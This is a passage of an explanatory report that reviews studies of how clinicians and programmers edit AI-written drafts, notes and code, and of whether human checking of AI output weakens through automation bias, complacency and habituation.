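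The estimate also assumes that every clinician would edit the draft into exactly the reply they would have written alone. The anchored translators in the previous section did not do this, and clinicians probably wouldn't either. They may leave an acceptable draft as it is even if they would have chosen different content. Clinicians could therefore edit less than the estimate suggests, whether because the draft is good enough or because they are anchored to it.

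One difference between the drafts and the replies does look like a weakness of the models. The researchers used a classifier to label what each reply contained, and the table compares clinicians with three small models that had no special instructions or training.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Models' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
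| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% |

Clinicians often asked for more information where the models offered an assessment and a plan. Correcting such a draft means replacing a plausible conclusion with a question, which is harder than fixing a sentence because the draft looks finished. The reply about the stomach virus in Biro and colleagues' simulation had a similar fault. It gave general advice when the case called for urgent concern, and three quarters of the physicians did not correct it.

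Training reduced the problem. After preference training, the small models asked about symptoms in 29% of their drafts, asked about medication in 20%, and gave an assessment in 28%. Plain training on the 144,000 real replies also reduced assessments, but left symptom and medication questions at 2% each.

Dartmouth announced the study in *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which warns that correcting a draft could take a physician longer than answering the patient from scratch. That is possible, particularly for long drafts, but the researchers didn't time anyone, so the study doesn't show it. An edit-F1 score doesn't measure the second it takes to delete a sentence or the time spent deciding whether the sentence is safe to keep, which can be much longer.

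### Notes written from the conversation

An AI scribe records the conversation between patient and physician and drafts a note for the patient's medical record, which the physician then reviews, edits and approves. The physician heard the conversation and can check the draft against memory, but may be doing so hours later, with a dozen other visits to remember. An error in a note can last longer than one in a message because other clinicians may rely on the record or copy from it.

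*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The vendor measured editing for 960 of these notes by dividing the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words by the length of the final note, which is equivalent to HTER without counting moved phrases. The median was 9.0%, and the middle half of the notes ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unedited.

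Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in their patients and specialties explain some of this, but the physicians were all correcting drafts from the same product, and it's unlikely that one physician's drafts contained 36 times as many errors as another's. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in taste, thoroughness and available time.

In a separate exercise, the physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They found missing information in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and information from the visit that was wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They rated most of these errors as mild or moderate. One draft, for example, listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. But 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. One included an instruction to start taking aspirin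 for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another included an incorrect statement that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

These figures reflect the physicians' own judgments of the drafts, so they can't show what share of errors the physicians caught. The 5.3% leaves out any errors they overlooked, and the true rate may be higher. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer notes than the project team had asked for. Nobody compared the drafts with recordings of the visits.

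The ear, nose and throat specialists illustrate how little the amount of editing reveals about errors. They gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score for quality, but changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes from their specialty for which the vendor had editing figures. Family doctors found more faults in their drafts and changed 8.3% of the words. The rated and measured notes were different samples, and both specialist samples were small. Even so, these specialists seem to have heavily rewritten drafts they did not consider wrong.

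### What clinicians change in notes

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, and two competing AI scribes drafted them. The researchers selected notes that contained edits, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often clinicians leave a draft unchanged. Eight coders labelled 713 edited passages, and a passage could have several labels.

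| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" becomes "Keppra 500 mg BID" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | An earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
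| Social context | 17.8% | "lives with spouse" added |
| Lay or medical wording | 7.2% | "pain" becomes "myalgia" |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Courtesy and empathy | 3.1% | A sentence about the pleasure of seeing the patient added |

The coders agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate, but clinical content clearly outweighed wording. Length and tone seem to matter more in patient messages, perhaps because a note's main readers are other clinicians who need the dose and the date.

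Some edits are almost certainly corrections. For example, clinicians changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, an odd way to prescribe it, to "500 mg", a usable dose. They also corrected misspelled names, changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, and moved a complaint to the correct side of the body. Most scribes have no access to the patient's chart, so they can't check even names the hospital has on file.

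Other edits add information that the model may not have had. Hand surgeons replaced general descriptions with findings for particular fingers and measurements of sensation. If the surgeon never said these aloud, the model could not have gotten them from a recording of the visit. Such an edit improves the note but is not evidence that the model made a mistake, which matters when training a model on the edits.

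A third group of edits changes how much certainty the note expresses. One clinician turned "no retinal or optic nerve disease" into "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". After a blood test came back negative, another replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin, with a suspected drug reaction. Adding "likely" or "obvious" adds little to the edit distance, but it shows the next doctor whether the question is still open.

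Clinicians also rearranged the drafts. They turned long paragraphs into numbered plans, moved a patient's surgical history to its proper section and cut repetition.

Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were right. Some edits may have been harmful, for instance if a clinician misremembered a dose that the scribe had recorded correctly. The researchers also looked only at what clinicians changed, so their study can't show which errors remained in the notes.

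### What an untouched draft can mean

At least three things could explain why the Davis physicians left 143 notes unchanged. A physician may have read the draft and found nothing to change, read it and missed an error, or approved it without reading it.

The drafts that physicians left untouched may all have been good. In the rating exercise, 68% of the drafts had no errors that the physicians considered worth penalising, far more than the share left untouched. Physicians evidently edited many acceptable notes for style or structure. A physician who cares less about style will leave more notes unedited, even if they check the facts just as carefully.

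Biro and colleagues' simulation makes the other two explanations hard to rule out. The researchers knew which drafts contained errors, and more than a third of the physicians sent those drafts unchanged. In ordinary work, nobody knows which drafts contain errors. Agents at Alibaba sent a growing share of suggestions unchanged, perhaps because they had learned when to trust the assistant or because they had stopped reading closely, and the figures fit both explanations.

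If untouched notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, a rough estimate is that 14.9% of 5.3%, or about 0.8% of all notes, would enter the record with a serious error and no edits. In the Davis pilot, that would be about 60 of the 7,545 notes. The real number is lower if physicians mostly leave good drafts alone. The estimate also excludes serious errors in notes that physicians edited elsewhere, which happened on every flawed draft in the simulation.

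Taylor recommends monitoring both heavily edited and untouched notes, because a change in either could be an early sign that physicians have become less vigilant. The Davis health system is also examining how the vendor's figures relate to the physicians' ratings. That would show whether untouched notes contain fewer errors than edited ones, as long as the person rating a note isn't the one who overlooked its errors.

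## What do programmers fix in AI-written code?

Software can check code in ways it can't check a letter. A misspelled function name usually stops a program from running, but a customer reply with a wrong date can still be sent. Programmers also keep better records than most offices, because their tools store successive versions of a project. But many corrections happen before anyone stores the first version, so the records miss them.

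### The stages of a change

Suppose the shop wants its website to show customers when their refund will arrive. A programmer gives the job to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. The agent writes a function that adds 30 days to the date of the return, although the shop pays refunds within 14 days.

The programmer may notice this and correct it in the editor. If they miss it, an automated test may fail. The programmer then saves the work as a commit, an entry in the project's version history that shows which lines changed. On many teams, the commit goes into a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Colleagues or review software can comment on the pull request before someone merges or closes it. If the merged code still contains the error, someone may later fix it with another commit or revert (undo) the change.

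| Stage | How the 30 might become 14 | What version history shows |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | The programmer types 14 or tells the agent to change it | Usually nothing, because the first commit already says 14 |
| Tests before the commit | A test that expects 14 days fails, and the agent or programmer fixes the function | Usually nothing |
| Review | A colleague objects and a second commit follows | Both versions, with the colleague's comment stored beside the pull request |
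| After merging | Someone changes the number or reverts the whole feature | The later commit, often without the reason |

Version history doesn't always show whether a person or an AI wrote a line of code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's agent Claude Code marks its commits by default, and researchers search for such marks to find agents' work. This method misses code that a programmer copies from a chat window, because that code has no mark.

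### Repairs before the commit

To see the repairs that version history misses, researchers have to watch people work or keep logs. The research organisation METR watched developers work in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

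The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs in Cursor. All of them said they had to modify AI code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% said they read every line. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the code alone, so the final commit would not show the AI attempt.

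The trial's better-known finding is that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. Since they misjudged their speed so badly, they may also have overestimated how carefully they read the AI's code.

In a February update, METR (2026) reported that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with later AI tools, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% withheld some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger. So the slowdown in the first trial is out of date, and the 44% acceptance rate may be too.

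More recent figures come from logs of almost 18,000 agent sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions came from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed a tool that links each session to the resulting commits. When the researchers could clearly match a session to its commits, they replayed the agent's edits and traced each line the agent had written.

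Of those lines, 59.4% reached a commit. People deleted 29.8% and replaced about 3% with lines of their own, and the agent itself rewrote about 8%. A translator typically changes a few words and keeps the sentence, but these programmers deleted roughly ten times as many lines as they rewrote. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

Programmers may delete working code because it is unnecessary, so a deleted line isn't always an error. The data also exclude sessions whose output the programmer abandoned entirely, so the true share of agent code that reaches a commit is probably lower than 59.4%. The figure was 44.3% in the first release of the data in April. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed.

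Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. These sessions made up 41% of the total, and their share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. People kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. The researchers note that the agent's output may have been better or the users less careful. Unedited clinical notes are ambiguous in the same way.

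### What compilers and tests miss

A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. It would reject a misspelled function name but accept 30 in place of 14, because both are valid numbers. A test runs the code on a known case and compares the result with the expected one, so it catches the 30 only if whoever wrote the test knew the refund policy. An agent that mistakenly writes 30 days into the refund code will probably write a test that expects 30 days too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports that AI-written tests can pass and look adequate yet be worse at detecting faults than tests written by people.

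METR (2026) studied what human review adds to automated tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests of a well-known benchmark. They also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR concluded that they would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

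Some rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so current agents might do better. But maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests, so much of the checking still required someone to read the code.

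Security faults are especially hard to notice because insecure code can do everything its user wants. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone and 0.15 for code they wrote with an agent. A finding is a warning, not a proven vulnerability, and people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects. The rate for joint work was close to the human rate, possibly because people who write part of the code also check the rest more carefully.

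An experiment with 44 professional developers gives less reason to trust human review. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared their work on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot helped them write working code, but none of them produced a fully secure solution with or without it, so Copilot can't be the whole cause. The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot, and many didn't recognise that their final code was insecure. Someone who doesn't recognise insecure code in their own work is unlikely to correct it in an AI draft.

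### Planted bugs

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers planted bugs in AI-written code before giving it to students, much as Sarti and colleagues planted errors in translations. Most were small, local changes that resembled mistakes students might meet anyway. The 30 in the refund function would be one example.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers in experiments that each used five short functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude found every textbook bug in every run, including an off-by-one error in dividing results into pages. When a bug could only be recognised with knowledge of the subject, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five reviews missed the error, questioned whether the data were sorted, and declared the implementation correct.

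These tests were small and involved no human reviewers, but a colleague who doesn't know the refund policy would face the same difficulty. Pairing the colleague with an AI reviewer may not help much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. With the reviews, the developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

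### What happens in review

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 such pull requests from 116,211 projects (*VeeReview*, 2026). According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises several of these studies, projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's and close most of the rejected ones without a comment on any particular line.

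It is hard to tell from a rejection what was wrong with an agent's code, because reviewers sometimes lose interest or someone else has already solved the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. It cautions that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment. A missing comment is therefore as hard to interpret as an empty edit.

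Edits made during review are easier to see because version history can contain both the agent's version and the person's correction. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found commits by developers in 4,339 (64%) of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. However, the researchers attributed every commit without an agent's mark to a developer, so some of these commits may be the work of unmarked agents.

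Reviewers' comments are less likely to lead straight to a change when an agent wrote the code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 47.6% of reviewers' conversations about human-written code led to a related change without further discussion, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. Conversations about AI-written code also took 11.8% more rounds. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), people's pull requests were more likely to be merged when they had more review activity, while agents' were less likely. Perhaps a long exchange with an agent often means the agent isn't fixing the problem.

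### A company that doubled its output

Open-source projects can turn away code they have no time to read, but a company that wants more code has to find a way to review it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

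The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, but can't determine how much of the rest AI caused.

The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

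| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after. The company mostly handled the extra work by letting more changes skip human review, and pull requests that received review comments took longer than before.

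Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain.

### What reverts, acceptance and persistence measure

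A revert rate can reveal failures that are obvious, serious and easy to undo. If the new refund page crashed the website, someone would probably revert it within minutes, and many such failures at the company would likely have shown up in the data.

The wrong refund date would probably not show up in the revert rate. Someone who noticed it would naturally change one number rather than remove the feature, and if nobody noticed it, there would be no revert to count. Agents also make small fixes easier, which could lower the revert rate even if errors became more common.

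Growth in the number of pull requests can also hide an increase in reverts. He and colleagues measured the share of all pull requests that undo earlier work, not the share of AI-written changes that someone later undid. If a team goes from 100 pull requests with two reverts to 200 with three, the share falls from 2% to 1.5%, even though the team is undoing more work. At the company, reverts per developer also increased, but more slowly than pull requests.

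Revert rates can also make agents' code look better than fix rates do. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects revert Claude Code's commits 32% less often than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one, and had people and a language model check whether each candidate fixed something the earlier change had introduced. Within 30 days, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had received such a fix. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high as for people's pull requests in the same projects over the same period (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The two studies cover different projects and agents, so their results don't contradict each other.

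Acceptance and persistence measure still other things. Suppose the programmer accepts the refund function unread, and customers see the wrong date for six months until a colleague changes the 30 to 14. The function counts as a success in the acceptance rate on the first day. A persistence check finds every line unchanged after three months and one line changed after a year. The fix never appears in the revert rate.

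Errors, like good code, can persist. In a study cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, automated checks found problems that agents had introduced, and 22.7% of these were still in the latest version of the projects. Good code can also disappear because a company drops a feature. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that later changes to AI-generated files mainly concerned features, and corrections were less common than in human-written files. Other research finds that corrections are more common in agents' code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes disagreements about how long agents' code survives to differences in measurement.

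People make most of these later changes, 83% in the first of these studies and 88% in the second. But when Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only verified fixes within 30 days, the agent that wrote the code opened 69.6% of the fixing pull requests and people opened 27.4%. So agents seem to do much of the early repair, and people most of the later development.

### When the correction is a prompt

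A programmer may have noticed the error even when the fix is under an agent's name. The programmer could have written "refunds take 14 days, not 30" and let the agent change the function, the test and the text on the page. As agents write more of the code, instructions like this replace corrections typed in the editor.

In Baumann and colleagues' data on Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. Another had asked for a change to a project's introductory file and interrupted when the agent began installing software. Users also often interrupted just after the agent had finished a plan and before it had changed any code, so some corrections now apply to a draft of the work rather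 than to the code.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start. They refined their requests as they went and left part of the checking to the agent. Developers also keep instructing agents during review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on pull requests written by people.

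For oversight, such a prompt should count as an edit if it corrects an error before anyone uses the code. A person has noticed that the 30 is wrong and had it changed, and it matters little whether the person or the agent typed the change. But a programmer who changes one number by hand can see the whole edit, while the agent produces a new draft, which may change the number in one place and miss another, or break something that worked. The correction is therefore complete only when someone has checked the result.

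Corrections made through prompts are harder to measure than direct edits. Some reflect a change of mind, and one sentence can cause the agent to rewrite 200 lines, so edit distance no longer resembles the person's effort. But a prompt such as "refunds take 14 days, not 30" gives the reason for the correction, which a changed number does not. The commit alone would not even show that a person had supplied the 14. An organisation that keeps the session log can therefore reach the fourth degree of recording with little extra work beyond analysing the log.

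## Does vigilance wear away as drafts become more reliable?

Some of the trends in the previous sections, such as the growing share of suggestions that Alibaba's agents sent unchanged, could mean that people check AI output less as they get used to it. These trends could also have other causes, such as well-founded trust or a heavier workload.

There is little doubt that people miss errors in AI drafts. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians missed two thirds of the errors. It is plausible but much less certain that people miss a larger share when the drafts are better. There is very little evidence that the same person gets worse at checking over months of use. An editor who misses 40% of errors both in the first week and a year later is a weak safeguard, but their vigilance hasn't declined.

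### Complacency and automation bias

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described complacency and automation bias in aviation long before language models existed. Complacency is checking a system less because it has been reliable. For example, an employee with three chats open might send a refund reply unread because the last fifty were fine. Automation bias is following a system's output instead of checking it. An employee might read "30 days" in a draft, half remember 14, and decide without checking that the software is probably right.

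Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag and to act on its incorrect output. Both occur in experts as well as novices. According to the review, simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

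Later evidence is more mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal will reoffend. When experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

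Checking might weaken as drafts improve because it takes effort and turns up fewer errors. Errors may also be harder to spot when they are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, mentions the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare.

Fluent text may also look as if someone has already checked it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research literature, and 22 reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking, even though the tool had mandatory checkpoints. The paper suggests that fluent, confident and well-structured output may make people feel less need to check, but it measured self-reported trust, not which errors people missed.

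Finally, responsibility can feel shared. The employee may assume that whoever installed the software tested its answers, while that person assumes that employees read every reply.

### Effort, early success and rewards

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of effort, early impressions and pay. They showed 2,784 people in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant either accepted it or marked it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the values, so they knew which were wrong.

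The researchers randomly varied whether people who rejected a value also had to type the correct one, whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus. They then scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

People who had to type the correct value accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall (68% with typing and 66% without). The extra work apparently made them less willing to reject values, but no worse at telling correct values from wrong ones.

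In post-editing, this extra work is unavoidable because the editor has to supply the correction. It can also be harder than in the experiment, where the right value was usually in a table on the same screen. An employee who suspects that 30 days is wrong may have to search for the refund policy first, and sending the draft unchanged is always less work.

Whether the first three values were correct or wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the rest. This counts against the idea that people come to trust a system and stop checking after it gets a few things right, because those who first saw three correct values would then have accepted more of the later errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with beliefs about AI too firm for three examples to change, or may have judged every value afresh.

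Vigilance could still wear away more slowly. The ten tables took about nine minutes on average, and anyone who relaxed after three correct values met four errors in the next seven tables. An employee who has seen 500 correct refund dates in a row is in a very different position. Participants also apparently got no feedback, so those who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. The software didn't record the order of the tables, so the researchers couldn't check whether people missed more errors towards the end.

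The bonus didn't improve accuracy either, but it was only £0.75, and participants may not have expected to be in the top 10%. Lack of motivation was probably not the problem for some errors, because participants caught 82% of the values with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

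Rewards did make a difference in an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

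The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

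In another of the experiments, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without payment or feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which one helped. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus without feedback and it had no effect, which suggests that feedback matters more, but the two studies also used different tasks and payments. People who edit refund replies usually don't get a bonus for accuracy or find out which errors they missed.

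In the remaining experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy, but there was no clear sign that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones.

These people chose to ask the chatbot, often presumably because they didn't know the answer. An editor has the job of checking a draft they didn't ask for, and may know the subject well. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how often editors would accept a wrong draft.

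### Who lets a machine's mistakes stand?

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitude towards AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance. Sceptical people missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Neither team could randomly assign attitudes, so something else that sceptics have in common could explain the difference.

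The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how unreliable the suggestions were. Four of the seven values that counted were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, not far below the average score. If only one draft in a hundred contained an error, rejecting everything would mostly produce harmful edits.

People may also treat the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right grade, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. About half read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI system had.

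When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague chose grades that were on average 1.4 points from the right one. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by only 0.2 points. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

Megalokonomou, an economist at Monash University in Australia, offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing a grade, and they rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the grade was harsh or generous. The same analysis suggests that teachers left more of a harsh grade in place when they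 saw the grader as responsible for it, which would fit the idea that responsibility feels shared.

Seeing an existing grade affected teachers more than being told it came from an AI. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Even when the grade came from a colleague, the average teacher corrected only about half of that error, despite having a list of the correct answers. Researchers found similar anchoring in translators.

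The AI label most clearly affected teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences between groups could be due to chance, but they give no reason to assume that the people most comfortable with AI will edit its drafts best.

Each teacher changed one number once, so the experiment can't show what happens with a page of text or after months of practice. Goulas and colleagues also made the right grade much easier to find than it is in real marking. They point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people either rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

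Experts can also trust AI too little. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, and access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A radiologist with too little trust in AI-drafted reports might catch many errors while editing them but also introduce new ones.

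### Do editors miss more when drafts are better?

To test properly whether vigilance declines as drafts improve, researchers would have to plant the same errors in good and bad drafts and compare the miss rates. The nearest result from translation comes from Liu and colleagues, whose editors removed a much smaller share of the major errors from GPT-4's drafts than from a weaker system's. But the errors left in a better draft may be harder to see, so the miss rate can rise even if editors stay just as vigilant.

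*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes older experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report and followed its wrong advice almost every time. This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the experiments compared having an aid with having none, so they don't show whether people check less as an aid becomes more reliable.

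*Counting the Bandages* examined what happens when a reviewer overrates the draft's writer, although its reviewer was an AI model. This reviewer checked less and let more errors through. At any given level of effort it accepted no more than before, so the extra errors came from reduced checking, not lower standards. The reduced checking saved 21 minutes per draft but caused 135 minutes of extra work later, assuming each escaped error added 600 minutes of work. It would have saved time overall if each escaped error had added less than about 95 minutes.

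Human editors may respond differently, and realistic error rates are hard to study with any kind of editor. In one of the paper's experiments, the set of drafts with a nominal error rate of 2% contained no errors, and the 5% set contained one. At a 1% error rate, editors would have to read about 5,000 drafts for researchers to observe their reactions to 50 errors.

### Does the same person get worse over months?

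The closest evidence comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked how people reviewed code written by AI agents. Over time, approvals rose and reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments on particular lines, and the two changes tended to go together. The paper considers three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the code was good, felt pressure from a growing backlog to approve it, or fallen into the habit of approving without much inspection. The paper favours habit, arguing that people who had merely learned to trust the code would approve more of it but still inspect it as closely.

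This argument isn't very convincing. Reviewers with good reason to trust an agent can reasonably spend less time on its code, and better code gives them less to comment on. The paper acknowledges that some of the reduction in effort may have been rational. Counting comments also doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. Measuring that would require planting comparable errors at the start and end of the period.

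Skill could also decline while vigilance stays the same. An employee who no longer looks up the refund policy may forget it and then fail to recognise a wrong date, however carefully they read. Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* summarises it, automation weakens people's skills through disuse while making skilled human judgement more necessary.

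Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which reported that repeatedly deferring to an AI during endoscopies can make doctors worse at diagnosis when they work without it. This is closer to an editor's situation than most of the evidence, because it concerns trained professionals who lost some of a skill they already had. But the study measured how well doctors perform alone, and they could get worse at that without getting worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

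Other studies concern people who are still learning. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes an experiment in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in an exam without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for mathematics retained less knowledge, and says that calculators and search engines did not cause this decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a study in which AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without making people significantly more efficient on average.

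These results are most worrying for new employees who start by editing refund replies and never learn to write one. For others, experience might help, since someone who has corrected the same wrong date ten times knows where to look. None of these studies tracked the same editors' miss rate over several months, so we don't know which effect is larger.

### Fewer errors, less checking

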